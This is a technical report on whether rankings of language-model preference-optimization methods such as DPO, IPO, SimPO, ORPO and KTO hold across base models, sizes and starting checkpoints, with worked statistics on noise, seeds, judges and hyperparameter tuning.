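# How rankings of alignment methods depend on the base model, its size and the checkpoint training starts from

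## What is ranked, and the three things that vary

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which a model learns from judgments that one response is better than another, or that a single response is good or bad. Researchers have proposed many methods for this stage since 2023, including DPO, IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO. Because training is expensive, a paper that introduces a new method usually ranks it against older ones on one model or a few.

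A paper might rank five methods on a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network; "8B" for short). A reader with a 3B model from another developer could save a good deal of computing by adopting the winner without repeating the experiment. But if the order doesn't hold on the 3B model, the reader trains with an inferior method and may never notice. Almost all the controlled evidence on whether rankings hold across models comes from models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small next to those that leading developers now sell.

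Developers still use these methods. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on training from human feedback, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, as trained with DPO, and Liquid AI's LFM2 as trained with a length-normalized version. He thinks that DPO produces a solid model rather than the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to reach higher peak performance in other ways.

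### From pretraining to preference pairs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer trains the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then went on to Florida politics, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

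Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example responses, so the model learns to imitate them. The loss has no term that lowers the probability of bad responses, so SFT can raise it. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the good responses in a dialogue dataset, and the probability of the bad responses rose as well.

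Preference training supplies the missing push. Its usual raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). A person or a stronger model makes the judgment. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the pairs and then trains the language model to maximize

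$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually a copy of the model at the start of preference training. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty on that distance.

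PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) maximizes this objective by sampling responses from the model during training, scoring them with the reward model and raising the probability of those that score higher than expected. A clipping rule limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. That average replaces the separate value network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward.

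The five methods below train a model on a fixed dataset, without a reward model or sampling during training. This takes little enough compute for one research group to compare eight or ten such methods.

### Five loss functions

Each formula gives the loss for one training example, and training minimizes the average. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to the whole response $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities, and $|y|$ for the number of tokens. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. One more abbreviation saves space:

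$$h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

This log-ratio is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy.

**DPO** (Direct Preference Optimization) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who started from the RLHF objective above. Its best possible policy has a closed form, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives $r=\beta h(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, and in that difference the prompt's term cancels. What remains is

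$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big).$$

Suppose $h(y_w)=2$, $h(y_l)=-3$ and $\beta=0.1$. The gap is 5, the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.47. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, but each equal increase lowers it by less than the one before.

**IPO** (Identity Preference Optimization) gives the gap a target instead:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

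The coefficient $\tau$ plays the same role as beta. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so the pair in the example already has zero loss, and widening its gap would raise the loss again. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain the motive in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. DPO drops the learned reward function, and with it a source of regularization, so it can drift toward a policy that always picks the same response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out a drawback of the fixed target, which is that IPO only adds a constant margin to the reference policy's log-ratio between the two responses. If the reference policy makes the rejected response far more likely, the margin may be too small to reverse the order.

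**SimPO** (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference policy. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, $g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)/|y|$, and puts that score where DPO has the log-ratio:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]-\gamma\big).$$

$\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should lead. Length matters because a response's total log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If every token has probability one half, the total is about −69 for a response of 100 tokens and −139 for one of 200, while the average is −0.69 for both. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that the average is close to what guides a model when it generates text, whereas DPO's log-ratio is not. In their DPO runs, the chosen response ended with the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

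**ORPO** (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) also works without a reference policy, and it folds SFT into the same loss. Let $P(y)=\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big)$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and let $\text{odds}(y)=P(y)/(1-P(y))$. Then

$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log P(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\Big).$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, and $\lambda$ weights the second. Hong and colleagues designed the method to start directly from a base model.

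**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs no pairs, only responses with a label of desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define its loss as

$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(h(y)-z_0))] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-h(y)))] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are 1 by default. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model and the reference policy, which the training code computes from mismatched prompts and responses in the same batch. Making every response more likely relative to the reference also raises $z_0$, which cancels the gain, so the loss falls only when the change is specific to the good responses. To train on preference pairs, a developer splits each pair into one desirable and one undesirable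 example.

| Method | Reference policy | Normalizes by length | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | pairwise |
| IPO | yes | no | pairwise |
| SimPO | no | yes | pairwise |
| ORPO | no | yes | pairwise, plus an SFT term |
| KTO | yes | no | pointwise |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Adding the same amount to both log-ratios in DPO leaves the loss unchanged, which is why, as Lambert notes, DPO can succeed on a pair while the probability of the chosen response falls. A pointwise loss adjusts each response's score separately. The distinction comes from *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who compared four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). KTO fits their definition of pointwise, since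 each response has its own term, but they did not test it.

A method's name does not fully specify the procedure either. Gorbatovski and colleagues run ORPO after a separate SFT stage, drop its SFT term and add a beta that the original lacks, so the ORPO they rank differs from the one in the paper that introduced it. Suitable values of beta also differ between losses. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, while the best DPO run on Llama 3.1 8B in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues used 0.003.

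### Where the scores come from

Three benchmarks recur in these rankings. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions from five datasets, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each of the model's responses against one that GPT-4 Turbo generated. The raw win rate is the share of these comparisons the model wins. Because such judges tend to rate longer answers higher, most papers also report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for response length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving queries and uses the same judge, but compares the model's responses with those of an older GPT-4. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems and needs no judge model, because a program can check the final number.

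The order of methods can depend on the benchmark even for the same model. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied several methods to the SFT model behind the chatbot Zephyr-β. DPO beat ORPO on GSM8K (40.0 to 36.5) but lost to it on BIG-Bench Hard (44.1 to 47.5), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. KTO led DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K and by 0.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A claim that a ranking transfers between models therefore has to rest on results from the same, named benchmark.

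### Family, size and starting checkpoint

Three properties of the model can differ between the published ranking and the reader's case. The **family** is the line of base models it belongs to, such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen. Families differ in pretraining data, architecture and how they split text into tokens. The **size** is the number of parameters. The **starting checkpoint** is the exact model that preference training starts from, which can be a base model, an SFT model or an instruction-tuned model that a company has released. For DPO, IPO and KTO, the starting checkpoint is usually also the reference policy, so changing it changes the loss as well as the initial weights.

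Swapping one released model for another tends to change several of these at once. For example, the two setups in Meng and colleagues differ in both the starting checkpoint and the preference data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the checkpoint. In the Base setup, the researchers fine-tuned a base model on a public instruction dataset and then trained it on the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. These pairs are off-policy, meaning that other models wrote the responses. In the Instruct setup, they took a released instruction-tuned model, sampled five responses from it for each prompt, and used a scoring model to pick the best and the worst as a new pair. For Mistral, the release also changed, from version 0.1 to version 0.2. The researchers did not know whether the released models had received only SFT or a full round of RLHF.

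Some comparisons come closer to varying one thing:

| Comparison | Family | Size | Starting checkpoint | Preference data and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues: Llama 7B to 30B | same | changes | same recipe | same |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues: Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B | same, but another release | changes | same recipe | same |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral 7B | changes | nearly the same | same recipe | same |
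| Gorbatovski and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5 7B | changes | nearly the same | other SFT data | both change |
| Meng and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, Base to Instruct | same | same | changes | preference data change |

Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the first generation of Llama for their size comparison because Llama 2 has no 30B model. Clean tests often use old models for reasons like this. The Qwen row is the least clean comparison because the researchers there trained and tested on mathematics instead of general instructions. A different ranking on Qwen could therefore come from the model family or from the task.

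In this report, a "setting" is one combination of base model, size, starting checkpoint, preference data and evaluation, and each ranking applies to one setting.

### Gaps that shrink and gaps that reverse

A simple sum makes the question precise. Hold the data and the benchmark fixed, and write the score of method $m$ on model $s$ as

$$S_{m,s}=\mu+a_m+b_s+c_{m,s}.$$

The constant $\mu$ is the overall average. The method effect $a_m$ is what method $m$ adds on average across models, and the model effect $b_s$ is what model $s$ adds whatever the method. The interaction $c_{m,s}$ is the rest, the part that belongs to this method on this model. (Real scores contain chance variation on top.) Subtract the score of method B from that of method A on the same model:

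$$S_{A,s}-S_{B,s}=(a_A-a_B)+(c_{A,s}-c_{B,s}).$$

The model effect $b_s$ has dropped out, so a better model can lift every method by 20 points without changing the ranking. Lambert writes that the algorithm matters "far less than the base model and the data", and the results of Meng and colleagues are consistent with this. The best of nine methods in their Mistral Base setup reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and eight of the nine did better than that in the Mistral Instruct setup. This evidence concerns the size of $b_s$ and, since the preference data also differ, the effect of the data. It doesn't show whether the order of methods transfers, which depends on the interaction.

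Two tables with invented scores show what an interaction can do. In the first, A's lead shrinks from model X to model Y.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30 | 42 |
| Method B | 24 | 40 |
| Gap (A − B) | +6 | +2 |

In the second, the lead changes sign between model X and model Z.

| | Model X | Model Z |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30 | 40 |
| Method B | 24 | 42 |
| Gap (A − B) | +6 | −2 |

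Both tables have an overall average of 34, and in both the second model scores 14 points higher than the first. In the X–Y table, A beats B by 4 points on average, and the interaction adds 2 points to that gap on X and subtracts 2 on Y. In the X–Z table, the average gap is 2 points, and the interaction adds 4 on X and subtracts 4 on Z, so B leads on Z. The order reverses only when the interaction works against the average gap and is larger than it. A paper that pooled X and Z would hide this reversal by reporting that A wins by 2 points, and a reader who then chose A for model Z would score 2 points lower than with B.

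Only the second pattern is a reordering, and only if the gaps are larger than noise would explain. The first can arise from the scoring scale alone. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 3B model to summarize Reddit posts, seven of their eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, which is so close to the ceiling that there is little room for a large gap. Restating the scores on a stretched scale, such as log-odds, can widen or narrow such gaps but cannot change which method is ahead on a given model.

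### Kendall's tau

With more than two methods it helps to have one number for how well two rankings agree. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. For $n$ methods there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $n_c$ of them agree and $n_d$ disagree, with no ties, then

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose four methods finish in the order A, B, C, D on one model and C, A, B, D on another. The two orders agree on four of the six pairs, because both have A ahead of B and D last. They differ on A against C and B against C, so $\tau=(4-2)/6\approx0.33$.

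With four methods, tau can take only seven values, and a high value is weak evidence that two rankings are related. Swapping two adjacent methods in a ranking gives a tau of 0.67 with the original. Four of the 24 possible orders have a tau of at least 0.67 with any given order, so a random order would reach that level one time in six. Eight methods give 28 pairs to compare, which makes tau a finer measure.

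Tau also weights every pair of methods equally, however large the gap between their scores. It falls by the same amount whether the top two methods swap places or the bottom two do, although only the first swap matters to a reader who just wants to use the best method.

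## Telling a real reordering from noise

A method's score depends partly on the test questions, the judge and the training seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). Changing any of these can reverse the order of two methods with close scores. If two methods rank differently on two base models, that is therefore weak evidence that the choice of model matters until someone has ruled out chance.

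### The test questions

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, and a different 1,319 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a benchmark on which each answer is right or wrong. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

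At 80% accuracy on GSM8K, the standard error of a score is 1.1 percentage points. If the errors in two scores are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.1^2+1.1^2}\approx1.56$ points. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equal methods would differ by that much only 5% of the time. Two independent scores near 80% therefore need to differ by about 3 points. In this report, a "resolved" gap is one that passes this test.

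The smaller the test set, the larger the gap between two methods must be to distinguish a real difference from noise. For two raw win rates near 50%, the gap must be about 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and 6.2 points on Arena-Hard (500 questions).

If the true gap equals the threshold, the measured gap will exceed the threshold only about half the time, since it falls below the true gap as often as above it. For an 80% chance of exceeding the threshold, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.4 points in the GSM8K example.

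The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM breaks that assumption because it poses the same mathematics problems in many languages, and Miller found that the correct standard error there was 1.9 times the simple one. Published error bars may be too narrow for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

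### Scoring both methods on the same questions

Two methods trained from the same checkpoint usually take the same test, and they tend to find the same problems hard. An unlucky draw of questions lowers both scores together and does much less to the gap. Paired analysis makes use of this by working with the difference on each question:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

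The covariance is positive when the two models succeed and fail on the same questions, and the noise in the gap between their scores shrinks as that overlap grows.

Suppose that, of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, only method A solves 75, only method B solves 45, and both or neither solve the rest. A leads by 30 problems, or 2.3 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the standard error of such a gap is roughly the square root of the number of problems on which the methods disagree, divided by the total number of problems. Here that is $\sqrt{120}/1319$, or 0.83 points, so the lead is 2.7 standard errors, which is enough to distinguish it from noise. With only the two overall scores, both near 80%, an analyst would use a standard error of about 1.5 points and could not distinguish the same lead from noise.

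Most papers publish only overall scores. For these, Wang suggests a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, which is that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. At 80% on GSM8K, this lowers the required gap from about 3 points to 2.2. Wang used only benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for scores from AI judges.

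Some of the remaining noise arises because a language model usually samples its answer at random, so it can solve a problem once and miss it the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, two scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang calls this prediction noise and found that in most comparisons it was larger than data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

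Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be distinguishable from noise. Pairing, which compares the models question by question, lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to 2 to 4.

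Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, removes sampling randomness, but Miller advises against using it to reduce noise. On a true-or-false question, a 60% chance of a correct answer becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes 0%, so scores vary more from question to question. In Miller's worked example, this added variance exactly equals the variance that greedy decoding removed from a single sampled answer.

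### Testing the reordering itself

A reordering involves two gaps, one on each model. Let $g_X$ be A's lead over B on model X and $g_Y$ its lead on model Y. The test for an interaction asks whether the two leads differ:

$$D=g_X-g_Y,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(D)=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(g_X)^2+\mathrm{SE}(g_Y)^2}.$$

Suppose A leads by 3 points on model X and trails by 1 point on model Y, each with a standard error of 1.6. The order flips in a table of results, but the difference between the two gaps, $D$, is 4 points with a standard error of 2.26. That is 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Neither gap is clearly different from zero on its own either, at 1.9 and 0.6 standard errors. These results are compatible with A having the same lead of one or two points on both models.

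If A's lead on X were 6 points instead, $D$ would be 7 points, or 3.1 standard errors. That would be good evidence that A's lead depends on the model, but it would not establish a reordering. The 95% interval for the gap on Y runs from −4.1 to +2.1 points, so A might be slightly ahead there too. To claim a reordering, an analyst has to show that both gaps differ from zero and have opposite signs, as leads of +4 on X and −4 on Y would. Whenever both gaps meet that standard, $D$ also differs significantly from zero, so testing $D$ separately is useful mainly for leads that shrink.

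The formula for $\mathrm{SE}(D)$ treats the two gaps as independent. If all four trained models answered the same questions, an analyst can get a better estimate of the standard error by subtracting the gap between A and B on Y from the gap on X for each question, then taking the standard error of the average of these differences.

An experiment that can detect one gap between methods often can't detect two. If each true gap is 2.8 standard errors, each has an 80% chance of passing a significance test, but the chance that both pass is only 64%. False reversals are more likely when a researcher searches every pair among eight methods than when the researcher names one pair in advance.

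### The training seed

The analysis so far treats the trained models as fixed, so it can show only that one particular DPO model beats one particular SimPO model. A reader who adopts a method will train a new model and needs to know whether the method would win again. For methods that train on a fixed dataset, the seed mainly sets the order of the training examples.

Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed made no difference, a test at the 5% level would flag 5% of the pairs as different. It flagged more than 5% on the benchmark nq and fewer on HellaSwag. So a statistically significant gap between two single runs can come from the training seed alone.

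The remedy is to train each method several times. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, the variance of the average over $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}^2.$$

Using more seeds reduces only the noise from seeds, because every run is tested on the same questions. For the same reason, an error bar computed from the spread between seeds leaves out the data noise.

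### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest published check of this kind on DPO's relatives. Li trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B with 20 losses, including DPO, using five seeds for each, for 100 runs in total. Li built the preference pairs from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems and scored the runs on GSM8K's test set.

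Li compared each of the 19 other losses with DPO using Welch's t-test, which checks for a difference between the averages of two groups of runs without assuming equal spreads. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equal. With 19 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 62%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so a loss needed a p-value of 0.0026 or less to count as different from DPO.

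| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Of the 19 methods, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO. It was 11.5 points worse, but Li ran it with a beta of 0.1, far below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend.

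Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO, but whether they can depends on what size of advantage the sweep could have detected. According to Li, five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.0 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But by a standard power calculation with five runs in each group, an 80% chance of detection requires an effect of about 2.0 standard deviations at the ordinary 5% level, and about 3.4 at the corrected threshold. The ordinary test would detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations only about one time in five.

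DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across runs. If another loss varied as much, its true advantage would have to be about 4.6 points for an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, and nearly 8 points after correction. Li would have needed a little over 20 seeds per method to detect a 2-point advantage with the same reliability, even without the correction.

ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's, with an uncorrected 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. A researcher who had planned only this comparison would have called the lead significant. The correction is appropriate for anyone who picked ORPO because it finished first out of 20, since the top score among many tends to be partly luck. But missing the corrected threshold doesn't mean ORPO and DPO perform equally well, because AlphaPO also missed it despite trailing DPO by 8 points.

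Showing that two methods perform equally well takes a different test. The researcher decides in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 2 points either way, and then checks that the plausible range for the gap lies inside those bounds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such equivalence tests. With bounds of 2 points, even the closest competitor in Li's sweep, a version of DPO with a hinge loss, would not pass. It finished 0.1 points ahead, with a 95% interval from about −3.3 to +3.5.

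The sweep therefore gives no reason to prefer any of these variants to DPO on this model and task, but it does not rule out that the choice matters.

### Seeds that changed nothing

Li also found that changing the seed had not changed the result in many of the study's runs. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

The cause was PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples and distributes them among the processors. It has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's software never passed it the run's seed, so every run used the same examples in the same order. The starting weights were also the same and the arithmetic was deterministic, so nominally different runs produced identical models. The standard deviation of 0.0 between them, which looked like remarkable stability, came from repeating a single run.

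Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each:

| Method | Score with the fault | Three seeds after the fix | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

Li reports that the five averages kept their order after the fix, but not all of the differences between them are reliable. SFT leads DPO by 5.3 points, and all three of its runs beat all three of DPO's by a wide margin. KTO leads DPO by 2.1 points, only about 1.6 times the standard error of that difference, and one of KTO's runs scored below two of DPO's. Before the fix, the results showed KTO ahead by 0.5 points with no variation.

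Li also divides by the number of runs instead of by one fewer, so the standard deviations for the reruns are a little too small. DPO's 0.61 should be 0.75. Any estimate from so few runs is rough. Even with five seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

The fault also casts some doubt on the 20-variant sweep. Li notes that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with byte-identical loss values on all five seeds, as the fault would produce. Identical training followed by greedy decoding, which Li used, should give identical accuracy, yet every loss in the sweep has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. These results seem inconsistent, and the p-values depend on those standard deviations, so the smaller differences are less certain than their p-values suggest. SimPO's deficit is large enough to remain credible, and the corrected reruns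 reproduce it at 10.4 points. In Li's comparison across four model sizes, several 7B scores still have a standard deviation of 0.0, so each is in effect a single run.

This fault is easy to check for. Two runs with different seeds should show different training losses almost from the start. If they never do, the seed isn't reaching the part of the program that should use it.

### A different judge

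Adding questions does not average out an AI judge's biases. If the judge scores a certain style higher, it will do so on every question, and methods that produce that style will rise in the ranking.

Methods can swap places when a benchmark barely separates them. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. Meng and colleagues reported scores from two judges. In their Mistral Base setup, SimPO beat SLiC-HF, an older ranking method, by 6.0 to 5.8 under GPT-4 Turbo but lost by 7.3 to 7.4 under GPT-4. They attribute such small differences to randomness and consider MT-Bench a poor way to tell methods apart.

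Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, ran a larger test as a by-product of introducing their own method. They took the checkpoints Meng and colleagues released from the Base setups, generated new responses, and judged them with GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Eight preference-trained checkpoints per base model appear in both studies: DPO, IPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO, SLiC-HF, CPO and R-DPO. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is as follows:

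| Base model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The lowest value, 0.21, reflects a large change in the ranking, with SimPO falling from first place to seventh of eight. But all eight Mistral checkpoints scored between 4.0% and 6.0% under GPT-4.1. Pang and colleagues publish standard errors of 0.6 to 0.8 points for the raw win rates, and none for the length-controlled scores. If the length-controlled scores are about as noisy, an unpaired comparison can't distinguish even the best checkpoint from the worst, and the new order is mostly noise. On Arena-Hard, where the same checkpoints were further apart, the top five kept exactly the same order.

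The comparison of SimPO with DPO on Llama 3 8B is more informative. On AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, SimPO led by 4.8 points under GPT-4 Turbo (20.3 to 15.5) and trailed by 2.7 under GPT-4.1 (14.0 to 16.8). The unpaired standard errors of these gaps are about 1.9 and 1.8 points. The gaps differ by 7.5 points, or 2.9 standard errors, so the change of procedure did affect SimPO's lead. It is unclear whether the change reversed that lead, because the second gap is only 1.5 standard errors, too small to distinguish from noise, although the first is large enough. Elsewhere in the paper, Pang and colleagues give SimPO's score as 13.2, which would make the second gap just large enough too.

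The judge may not explain all of this, because the responses changed too. The raw win rate of the Llama SFT model rose from 4.6% to 10.2%, while KTO's fell from 12.4% to 4.0%. A judge that was only stricter would have lowered both. Different generation settings or a judge with different preferences could produce this pattern.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, report a smaller reversal. Their method, UIDPO, replaces SimPO's average log-probability with a measure of how evenly information is spread over a response. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges. SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge (51.9% to 49.0%), but UIDPO did when Llama 3.3 70B was (63.2% to 60.8%). Changing the judge also raised the starting model's score from 26.0% to 45.8%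 before either method was applied, so scores from different judges should not be combined in one ranking.

Li and Xu estimate the error from training and evaluation at about 2.5 points and regard the two methods as comparable. The reordering test supports this. With a standard error of about 1.75 points on each score, the two gaps are 1.2 and 1.0 standard errors, and the difference between them is 1.5 standard errors. The SimPO model they trained with the parameters of the best released version scored 1.8 points below that version under the same judge, which is more than half of the 2.9-point gap between the methods.

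To isolate the judge's effect, a researcher would have to save one set of responses from each method, have both judges score them, and compare the score gaps between methods question by question. This requires no further training, and pairing the scores by question would remove much of the noise that makes these comparisons inconclusive.

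## Giving every method a fair tuning on every model

Even when tests rule out noise, a gap between two methods can come from how the researcher configured them. SimPO's large deficit in Li's sweep may be an example, because its beta there was at most a twentieth of the value Meng and colleagues recommend.

Beta is a hyperparameter, a value that the researcher chooses before training. Two others matter here: SimPO's margin $\gamma$, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's weights. Holding hyperparameters constant across models looks like good experimental control, but it can create a reordering by itself. Suppose a beta of 0.1 suits method A on a small model and method B on a large one (the scores are invented):

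| | Small model, beta 0.1 | Small model, best beta | Large model, beta 0.1 | Large model, best beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50 | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| Method B | 44 | 48 | 64 | 64 |

With beta fixed, method A wins by 6 points on the small model and loses by 4 on the large one. With the best beta for each method and model, A wins by 2 on both. The interaction $c_{m,s}$ includes the points a method loses to a poor setting, so a study with fixed hyperparameters would report them as an effect of the model.

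### How far the best settings move

Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best beta separately on each model. These are the winning values for four methods:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 |
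| ORPO | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO's best beta rose by a factor of 20 and ORPO's fell by a factor of 500. The task may account for part of the change, since only the Qwen models were trained on mathematics. The table also doesn't show by how many points a wrong beta lowers the score. When neighbouring values score almost equally well, noise can determine which one scores highest.

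Beta values differ between methods partly because the methods scale their scores differently. DPO sums its score over tokens while SimPO averages it, so for a 200-token response, a beta of 0.01 in DPO has roughly the same effect as a beta of 2.0 in SimPO.

The best value of beta in SimPO also depends on the preference pairs. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), raising beta strengthens the updates from pairs that the model still orders wrongly and weakens those from pairs it already separates well. The right balance depends on how many pairs of each kind there are. The model being trained scores the pairs, so a different starting model can change the right balance even when the data stay the same.

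How much tuning matters varies by method and task. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), DPO did better at lower betas, but its results also became more variable, while SimPO's results varied relatively little with beta or the margin. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that DPO's beta and learning rate had only modest effects on paraphrase detection, where each response was a right or wrong label.

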